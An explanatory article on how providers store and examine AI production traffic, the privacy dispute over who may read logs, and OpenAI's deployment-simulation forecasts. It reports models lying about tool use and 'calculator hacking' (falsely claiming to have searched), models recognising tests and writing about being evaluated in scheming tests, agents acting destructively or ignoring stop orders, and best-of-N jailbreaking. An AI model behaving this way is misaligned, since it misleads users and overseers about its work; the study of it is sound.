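# Analysing AI production traffic for misuse and failures, and the limits set by access and privacy

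## What production traffic is and who holds it

Production traffic consists of the prompts, responses, tool calls and metadata from real people's use of a deployed AI system. A log is a stored record of that traffic. The provider (the company that runs the model) keeps logs to let users return to old chats, to catch people who use the model for fraud or hacking, and to find the model's failures. The logs also contain medical worries, unreleased source code and other people's bank details, and few people outside the provider's staff can study them.

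In an invented example, a developer at a payroll firm opens a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands on the user's computer, and types: "March payslips are wrong for part-time staff. Find out why and fix it." The agent searches the code and queries the company database, which returns forty employees' names, salaries and bank details. It finds a rounding error, corrects it and reports back in two lines. The agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and runs one of Anthropic's strongest models. The firm has turned on the agent's monitoring feature and kept the default settings.

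| Part of the record | In this session | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The complaint about payslips | The developer; Anthropic's approved reviewers, if safety systems flag the session; the employer only after changing a setting |
| Response | The two-line report | The same people on the same conditions |
| Tool calls and results | The database query and the forty rows | The developer and Anthropic's reviewers, as above; the employer gets the tool's name, running time and data size, and the command only after changing a setting |
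| Account data | Work email, account ID, organisation ID | The employer and Anthropic |
| Timestamps | The time of each step | The employer and Anthropic |

The employer's copy goes to a server that the employer controls. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it includes the developer's email address when available, but the text of prompts and responses is redacted by default. An identifier links each event to the prompt that triggered it, so anyone with the full record can retrace the afternoon step by step. The developer's laptop keeps the whole session in plaintext, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic also received the forty bank details, along with everything else, because the model needed those rows to work on them.

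Anthropic keeps that copy for at least 30 days, a condition it attaches to its strongest models in *Covered Models*. By default, none of its staff can read the copy. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows a small set of approved reviewers to access it through a controlled path, for instance when automated systems flag a conversation. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

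### Who holds the logs

In consumer chat, where a person uses their own ChatGPT or Claude account, the provider holds the conversation. OpenAI says its staff and contractors may read one to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. By default, Anthropic gives its employees no access to chats, with exceptions for chats that users share as feedback and for enforcing its usage policy. A small number of staff who work on training can also see the chats of users who allow training, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

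API traffic comes from other companies' products, which send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). The person typing may not know whose model is answering, and the provider may know only the account of the company that made the product. Either company can keep a copy of the traffic. OpenAI divides its copy into abuse-monitoring logs and "application state". The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature needs to store to work, and some of it lasts until the customer deletes it.

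Businesses can use a model through a cloud host instead of directly through its provider. Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to other companies' models this way, and the logs usually stay with the host. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud division stores and processes any retained prompts and outputs itself and does not share them with the model's maker. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts to OpenAI models on its Foundry platform with OpenAI. Microsoft's own employees read the flagged prompts, request by request and with a manager's approval. But according to Anthropic, requests to Claude on the same platform go to Anthropic's infrastructure, so who holds the data can depend on the model as well as the host.

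The company that holds the traffic can also change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock service had to let Amazon send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. For every earlier model, the data had stayed inside Amazon's boundary. Under Amazon's current terms, Fable 5 traffic stays with Amazon.

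Enterprise chat looks like consumer chat, but the employer has some control over the records. An administrator may be able to access, export, audit and delete an employee's conversations, uploaded files and sign-in activity, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the workspace owner, who alone has the most sensitive permissions, can retrieve a time-stamped record of conversations through a compliance tool that OpenAI sells to regulated industries. Colleagues cannot automatically see each other's conversations.

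Coding-agent traffic can fall under different rules depending on the account used for the session. If the payroll developer had signed in with a personal account, any special retention terms the employer had agreed with Anthropic would not have covered the session. Anthropic's retention period for personal accounts with training switched on is five years.

Retention is how long a holder keeps a log before deleting it. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, though companies define it differently. In AWS's *Data retention*, it means that Amazon writes no request or response to durable storage and passes none to the model's maker. OpenAI's version keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but certain features may still store application state, and OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier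 flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic normally does not offer zero retention for its strongest models, with a temporary exception for some business customers.

### Misuse and failure

Misuse is the use of a system for ends its provider forbids, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Failure is undesired behaviour by the model itself, whatever the user intended. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour in ChatGPT and divided them similarly, into disallowed content (such as sexual material) and misaligned actions (such as deceiving the user about tool use). One conversation can easily contain both misuse and failure. If a user asks for forbidden material and the model supplies it, the user has misused the system and the model has failed to refuse.

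Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's bookkeeper and asks a model for a polite letter telling suppliers that the company's bank details have changed. The model writes it, and the suppliers pay the fraudster. This is clearly misuse, but whether the model also failed depends on the information it had. Real bookkeepers send such letters all the time. If the user had asked ten minutes earlier how to make an email appear to come from someone else's domain, then the model missed a warning sign and failed too. Without some such clue, the log contains only an ordinary business letter, and even a careful reader couldn't detect the fraud from it.

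Comparing accounts may reveal evidence of misuse. In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio, its system for summarising usage patterns (since renamed Anthropic Insights), to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that no individual conversation had broken the rules, but similar prompts across many accounts revealed the network.

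Suppose a user tells an agent to "tidy up the project folder", and the agent deletes a directory of old-looking files, including the only copy of a client's data. Nobody had a forbidden purpose. It still counts as a failure, even though the order was vague, because the user did not want the data gone and the agent could have followed the order just as well by listing the files and asking before deleting them. If the user had instead written "delete everything in here, I have backups" and been wrong about the backups, the mistake would be the user's, because the agent would have done nothing undesirable given the information it had.

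The cases require different evidence. To recognise the deleted files as a failure, a reviewer needs the transcript and the tool results, but not the user's identity. Recognising the fraudster may well require the user's other sessions, or other users' sessions. De-identification removes account links and details that name a person, so the reviewer can no longer connect those sessions. Williams and colleagues could count failures in de-identified conversations, but a fraud investigator would struggle with the same files.

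### Tests and traffic

Providers test their models before release, and much of that testing is adversarial. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. It works from a threat model, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as an account of the system, its vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. The usual score is the attack success rate, the proportion of tests the system failed.

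A red team's attack success rate is easy to mistake for prevalence, which is the share of conversations, or of turns within them, in which a behaviour occurs. Suppose a red team gets a model to write a working phishing kit in 200 of 500 attempts, a success rate of 40%. If one real conversation in 100,000 contains such an attempt, and real criminals succeed as often as the red team, the prevalence is 4 conversations per million. If ten times as many criminals try next month, the prevalence rises tenfold while the attack success rate stays at 40%. A provider therefore needs production traffic to measure how often a behaviour happens, because red-teaming only shows what someone can make a model do.

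Failure rates also depend on the unit counted. A 50-turn coding session with one lie counts as one bad conversation out of one, or as one bad turn out of 50. Williams and colleagues graded only the final assistant turn in each sampled exchange, so their rates are per turn.

Tests have other weaknesses as a guide to ordinary use. Someone has to think of a problem before writing a test for it, and test writers choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble. Models can also often recognise a test, which may change how they behave. When asked to label conversations as real or as evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of the material in traditional, mostly synthetic test sets, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

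But traffic data covers only the users and products that someone sampled, and the samples leave out a lot. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI based their main forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' own traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with a file attached. They would have left out a session like the payroll one. Anthropic's first large Clio study used a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its chat site. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it leaves out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. We can therefore learn little from either company's prevalence figures about what happens inside a bank or a hospital that has built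 its own product on the model.

Traffic is also a poor place to look for very rare events. In a random sample of N conversations, the chance of catching at least one instance of a behaviour with prevalence p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A sample of a million conversations therefore has roughly a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI estimates that its own method works down to a prevalence of about one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red teams for rare, severe harms. Even once in ten million conversations is far too often for a model to help with a biological weapon, so nobody should wait for that failure to appear in a sample.

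### Why conversations are sensitive

Conversations with a chatbot reveal more than the searches and clicks that companies have logged for decades, partly because people explain themselves. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite research on real conversations in which users routinely described mental health struggles, medical symptoms, money troubles and relationship problems. People also tell chatbots things they would rather not tell another person. Doctors and lawyers would owe them professional confidentiality, but no equivalent protection covers a chatbot, and a court can demand the transcript.

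Logs also contain material that users didn't type. Users upload files, and many systems fetch documents automatically, so a log can accumulate contracts, support tickets, financial statements and database records. Memory features carry details from one conversation into the next.

Stored conversations sometimes leak. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese provider DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. More than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became searchable on the web after users pressed a "share" button. Mireshghallah and Li list both among a series of incidents caused by weaknesses in the storage or interface around the model, not by the model itself.

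De-identification only partly protects users. Software can quite reliably detach a chat from an email address, but it has much more trouble with messages that identify the writer without a name. If someone mentions being the only vet in a small town and going through a divorce, any neighbour could tell who they are. Anthropic unlinks chats from user IDs before any review for model improvement and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but it still advises users to think twice about entering health records, passwords or confidential documents. De-identified copies can also remain after a user deletes the original. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

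All of these protections belong to the account holder, who at least chose to use the system and can opt out of training or delete a chat. Much of what users disclose, such as a sister's drinking, a colleague's suspected affair, a tenant's unpaid rent or a patient's scan, is about other people, who agreed to nothing. Mireshghallah and Li note that when a conversation runs through an app built on a provider's API, the people whose data it contains typically cannot know about the sharing or control it. The forty employees in the payroll session, for example, have no account with Anthropic and no setting to change. Even if the developer's name were removed from the log, theirs would still appear in the query results unless a filter caught them.

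## Four views on who should examine users' conversations

People disagree about whether the provider, the customer, outside researchers or nobody should examine a session like the payroll developer's. The camps overlap. For example, OpenAI doesn't let its staff read some business customers' prompts but lets them review consumer chats for abuse. Anthropic's 2026 retention rule started much of the argument, and Anthropic has since built an alternative to it.

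### The provider should keep traffic and examine it

Anthropic has made this case most fully, because in June 2026 it had to tell customers why they could no longer use its strongest models without a 30-day record. It mainly argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. One example it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^500). Nearly all of the 500 look like odd requests that the model correctly refused, and a system that discards each request after checking it can't count them.

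Espionage and extortion campaigns can spread over many more requests, and misuse of a stolen access key can be hidden in the same way. If a criminal steals a bank's key, every request they send carries valid credentials, and only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic would reveal the theft. In that case, the data Anthropic keeps on the bank's traffic helps protect the bank itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the abuses the company has seen, along with fraud and cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own.

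The provider can also act on what it sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, using both typed prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network. Each victim would have seen only one affectionate correspondent, and a local police force might have seen a handful of complaints. The whole argument depends on the premise that only the provider can both see such accounts side by side and shut them down.

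That premise looks strongest in consumer chat, where no company security team stands between the user and the provider. When users seem to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can refer them to the police, according to Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis, a critic of stored chats, would like providers to offer a mode in which they cannot read conversations, but he concedes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

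Nobody who holds this view is asking for staff to browse conversations, and Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. But customers have to take much of this on trust, and Anthropic doesn't say in either statement how much more misuse it catches by keeping records for a month instead of a day.

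### Content should stay under the customer's control

OpenAI accepts most of Anthropic's facts but rejects its conclusion. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), the company agrees that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and adds its own examples, such as attackers who disguise a threat as routine research, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. But it argues that automated systems can compare the interactions, on storage that the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI then receives a safety signal, a short automated alert giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse, without the conversation. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to send OpenAI more, for instance to appeal against a ban.

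Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, doubts that safety and privacy conflict at all. The talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that the usual framing wrongly assumes that safety requires "broad visibility into user data". Tetali argues that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safeguards and also give customers guarantees that an auditor can check, which a written policy can't give. The difficulties Tetali lists include appeals, incidents and software updates.

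Banks, hospitals and law firms object to outside reviewers because they owe confidentiality to clients and patients who are not party to the conversation. Even a careful reviewer at an AI company is a stranger to those people. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and many said that anyone who reviewed a flagged conversation had to be one of their own staff. Rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and the companies' own teams already have the training and clearance. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data must also notify all of its own customers and update their contracts.

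These customers do not object to monitoring itself. They have long watched their own staff for signs of theft or sabotage, and they wanted help watching agents too. One bank described the arrangement it wanted: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The forty employees in the payroll session, whose employer already holds their bank details, would probably also prefer this arrangement.

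The arrangement works best when the customer is honest and the culprit is a thief or a stray agent. If the customer is the culprit, an alert sent only to the customer tips off the person responsible. OpenAI's design avoids this by also sending a signal to OpenAI, but OpenAI may then have to decide whether to ban an account based on a category and a severity score, and a hired security tester could easily produce the same score as an attacker.

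Customer control also does little for the ordinary user. Someone with a free ChatGPT account has no cloud storage, encryption keys or compliance department. OpenAI made its offer to eligible API customers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that OpenAI saw Anthropic's retention rule as a chance to win customers. Anthropic has since followed with its own customer-held monitoring, which reached public beta in November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

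### Outsiders should be able to ask their own questions

A provider that examines its own traffic also decides what everyone else learns about it. Gabriel Nicholas argued for outside access in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. He objected that AI companies let researchers attack their products to find flaws but told them nothing about how people used those products. As a result, he argued, governments could not tell which harms were common and which were merely possible, so they could not decide where to spend limited money. They also had no way to investigate harms that nobody had thought of yet.

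The problem is less acute with social media because, as Nicholas points out, much of what people do there is public. Anyone can scroll through a social network and count the scam adverts they see. A chatbot conversation is usually between one person and the provider's product, so outsiders can't observe it in the same way.

Researchers can make this argument without accusing the labs of lying, because a company could publish only accurate charts and still leave others out. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads a project to collect and analyse real conversations independently. Reuel says of Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

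There is some evidence of selective publication. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economics team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The sources were anonymous, and the company replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Their complaint concerned research on jobs and growth, not fraud or failures in chat logs, but a finding that thousands of users had got dangerous help from a model would embarrass the company that made it at least as much as a bad employment forecast.

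Anthropic (2026), itself a provider, argues that "real oversight needs external researchers asking their own questions" and publishing the answers independently. It says that data on real use "is concentrated in a handful of labs" and that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. Researchers can use public collections of conversations instead, but these skew towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions chose their own questions and published independently, though a provider can decline to renew such access.

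CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, suggests ways round that dependence. Researchers can cooperate with the companies, but they can also ask users to donate their own records, and governments can compel the companies to share data.

Advocates of outside access also differ about how much outsiders need to see. Counts could be enough for policymakers who want to rank harms. The Center for Humane Technology, a US group critical of the technology industry, wants transcripts that follow the same people over weeks and months, ideally without identifying details, because clinicians cannot study how a chatbot affects someone from aggregate summaries. But long histories are the hardest records to anonymise, since every extra week adds details that could identify the user.

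### Nobody should routinely look

Privacy advocates focus on what can happen to a record once it exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wants laws that minimise the personal data that AI companies collect, use, keep and disclose. If a company stores a lot of data about its users, EFF argues, police and private litigants will eventually demand it. Christakis points out that the same stored conversation can be referred to the police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit or stolen by hackers. These risks exist whatever the provider's reason for keeping the conversation, so a log kept to catch hackers may end up with a divorce lawyer.

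EFF is mainly worried about governments, and its immediate demands are that police get a warrant and that companies fight bulk requests. It does not rule out automated safety checks by providers. The makers of encrypted chat services go further by building products that leave the provider unable to read conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that an interface should accurately reflect what happens behind it. Signal conversations are as private as they look, whereas ChatGPT and Claude feel like a private journal even though the company can access what users write. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* quotes him calling chatbots the first major medium that "actively invites confession", and reports his fear that advertisers will exploit what people confess. His own chatbot, Confer, encrypts prompts and responses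 so that only the user can read them.

Meta offers something similar as an option. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) quotes the company's promise of a space to think "without anyone watching". The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that Meta could previously read people's conversations with its assistant. The company therefore does not seem to have adopted the principle, but it evidently thinks some users want privacy.

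### Firms that run their own models

Some businesses have reached a similar position because they want to protect their trade secrets. An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the 30-day rule. A month after it took effect, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that they could lose their know-how by relying on the leading labs. Microsoft and Palantir sell software to the same businesses, so they had a commercial interest in the warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on enterprise data. Some large customers nevertheless now limit which models their employees may use and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. They also worry about metadata, which the labs describe only vaguely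 and collect even when they don't train on it.

A company can avoid having a provider examine its conversations by running an open model, whose files anyone can copy, on its own chips or in a cloud environment that it controls. Executives have begun to call this "sovereign AI", a phrase that used to refer to governments. It takes more technical skill, and the company may have to give up the best performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, described the arrangement to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". The company also becomes responsible for detecting misuse. If someone steals its credentials, no provider will be comparing traffic from week to week to notice the change.

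If the payroll firm ran its own model, Anthropic would receive nothing, but the employer could still keep and read every word the developer typed. The firm would gain privacy, but the developer, who might want to ask the agent about stress or a pay dispute, could well be worse off than before.

### Do people stop asking for help when watched?

EFF warns that without privacy protections, users would be "chilled" in using AI for learning, expression and seeking help. Its example prompts ask how to get abortion pills, how to protect yourself at a protest, and how to escape an abusive relationship. The argument is roughly that people confide in chatbots because they expect no consequences. Once they know that someone may be checking, even an innocent question becomes risky, because it can resemble one asked with bad intent. Since they don't know what will be flagged, they avoid the whole subject.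 On this view, the loss falls on lawful users, often those who most need help, and providers can't see it because their logs don't include questions people decided not to ask.

The best causal evidence comes from outside AI. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that drew attention to data collection. For one topic, the neutral article covered a new abortion ban in US states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how the data might be used.

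After reading the data-collection version, the same people were less comfortable sharing an opinion online than at other times, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching for information on the topic, and could paste in a link to show that they had, fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%.

Those effects are small, and it is unclear whether they build up. People who received more of the data-collection versions over the six weeks were somewhat less comfortable searching than other participants, but not significantly less willing to share opinions or disclose facts. That comparison was a weak test, because the random draw gave most people a similar number of these versions, around 13 of the 19. Another problem is that an article about women deleting apps in fear may be more alarming than an article about a new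 law, whoever is collecting the data.

Festic and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. After the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, traffic to 48 sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. But in an experiment with 500 people, mostly female Austrian students, teaching participants about data collection did not make them more guarded. People may also feel differently about a chatbot company's fraud filter than about surveillance by an intelligence agency.

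Research on chatbots themselves mostly consists of interviews. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried that the government might obtain their conversations about reproductive health, and some thought that certain words or a user's location could get a conversation flagged as criminal. Some interviewees in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) felt constantly monitored by moderation systems, and one feared being reported for expressing political dissatisfaction. The fear is plainly real, but interviews with chatbot users cannot show how many other people were frightened off.

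Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third their finances. This may be only weak evidence against a chilling effect, because many users may not know who can read their chats. In *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people they trusted, but only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. If that figure is right, users' current openness is a poor guide to how they would behave once they understood who could read their chats.

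The evidence supports a modest chilling effect in general, but the size of the effect in chatbots is unknown. A provider could measure it fairly easily by showing a random group of users a plain notice that automated systems check their chats, then comparing how often that group and other users raise health, abuse or legal problems. This comparison would itself require examining conversations.

### The disputed facts

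Some of this disagreement is about values, and no measurement will settle it. Better data on chilling effects won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to read a diary even if its owner never finds out. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that much serious misuse is visible only across sessions or accounts. If that share is small, or if providers can find nearly all of it in a few hours of records, the case for keeping a month's traffic is weak. A provider can also monitor only the people who use its service. A fraudster can download an open model as easily as a bank can, and the more fraudsters do so, the less misuse the provider can find in its records.

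Customer control depends on how accurately machines can assess what they flag. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,090 alarms among a million accounts, and only 90 would be correct. Anthropic itself says that human review of flags still adds value by clearing false alarms. If an alert contains too little information for OpenAI's staff to do that, either the customer does it or innocent accounts get banned.

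The case for outside access depends on outsiders finding things that providers miss or hold back. Privacy advocates would resist it much less if someone could count patterns in conversations without exposing the people who had them. If that proves impossible, each new group of researchers with access adds to the risk that EFF wants to reduce.

The main unknown about sealed chats is how much harm would go unnoticed. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what users asked. Users could still share their conversations with researchers, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that people who know they are being studied may behave differently. Research that relied on volunteers would therefore also have a chilling effect.

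## What traffic shows about model failures that tests miss

A provider can find failures by reading its traffic after a release, but by then users have already encountered them. OpenAI has tried to find them earlier by taking conversations that people had with one model and replaying them with the next model before its release, a method it calls deployment simulation. In their June 2026 study of the method, Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the traffic that followed, so the study provides unusually direct evidence of how much traffic adds to ordinary testing.

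### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave there. It draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which it calls the prefix, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If a user planning a holiday had asked "so which of those hotels is cheapest in June?", GPT-5.4 would get the question and everything before it, but not GPT-5.2's answer.

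An automated audit searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of bad behaviour, and OpenAI adds any that it finds to its list. OpenAI then freezes its graders, which are language models with written instructions for deciding whether a reply shows a particular behaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast of the share they will flag after release. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI runs the same graders on its replies to users and compares the two rates. If OpenAI could reword the graders' instructions at that stage, it might unintentionally move the real rate towards the forecast.

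OpenAI replays only one reply per conversation. A real user would react to the new reply, and the rest of the conversation might then differ. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 20 categories ranged from hate and sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues could make forecasts for three of the four models, since GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data. They made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then,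 but the model was already in use.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, made of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. It uses them in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and in launch decisions. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

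Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were about extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not detect a change between them. In real traffic, however, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. These rates are so low that a sample of 200,000 conversations contains only a handful of cases. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10, against 9 of 10 for the method it was compared with.

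Simulation did less well against the much cruder method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly better overall (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an improvement).

Across all three forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of absolute differences. The correlation is high mostly because the same failures stay common or rare from one model to the next. In the figures that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the simulated forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while GPT-5.2's old rates correlate almost as well, at about 0.87.

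Simulation should be most useful when something changes. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the old rate 8 times. Some of the individual forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
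| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, OpenAI correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. The last row is the worst miss in the study. OpenAI expected calculator hacking to fall by 85%, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In April 2026 nobody could have known which of these two forecasts to believe. The 8-of-11 score has the same weakness, because nobody could have picked out the categories it covers before seeing the results.

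Most errors were far smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

The team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of the large errors. Neither the model nor the conversations had changed, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replaying. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from ChatGPT, and it has since fixed the mismatch.

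That is encouraging, but the improved method needs its own check. OpenAI reported in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with the newer version of the simulation, the median error was still a factor of 1.5.

Conversations also change over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI updates its models' standing instructions during a deployment, so not all of the weekly variation comes from users. Still, a provider that compares two models using traffic from different months may mistake a change that would have happened anyway for an effect of the new model.

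### Calculator hacking

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what a £2,340 invoice comes to with 20% tax. The model uses its web browser tool to do the sum, then behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The total, £2,808, is correct, but the model's account of how it got the total is false. A user who believes it searched may trust the figure more than they should.

OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and became that model's most common misaligned behaviour in the traffic OpenAI studied. Tests are likely to miss it because hardly anyone would think to write one for it before seeing it happen. Replaying GPT-5 conversations could reveal it in the new model even if the original conversations didn't contain it, because ordinary questions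 were enough to bring it out.

But OpenAI had already released the model and knew about the behaviour when Williams and colleagues ran their audit on the simulated GPT-5.1 traffic. They found that the automated audit would have surfaced the behaviour before release. It is less clear that staff preparing a launch would have picked it out from the audit's other leads and acted on it. People who know what an audit should find can also tune it to find that thing, even unintentionally. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence", since it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

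The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misalignment. If the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out any new failure more common than about one in 35,000 replies. One retrospective success is only weak evidence for that assumption.

### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether their replays were evaluations. It labelled 5.12% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.38% for real traffic and 98.9% to 100% for ordinary tests.

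The tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests tended to involve students' homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention the possibility in its own reasoning. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 26.8% of runs of tests designed to provoke scheming, where a model covertly pursues an aim that its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2 wrote that its alignment was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. This suggests that simulating conversations by replaying chats avoids much of the distortion found in artificial tests.

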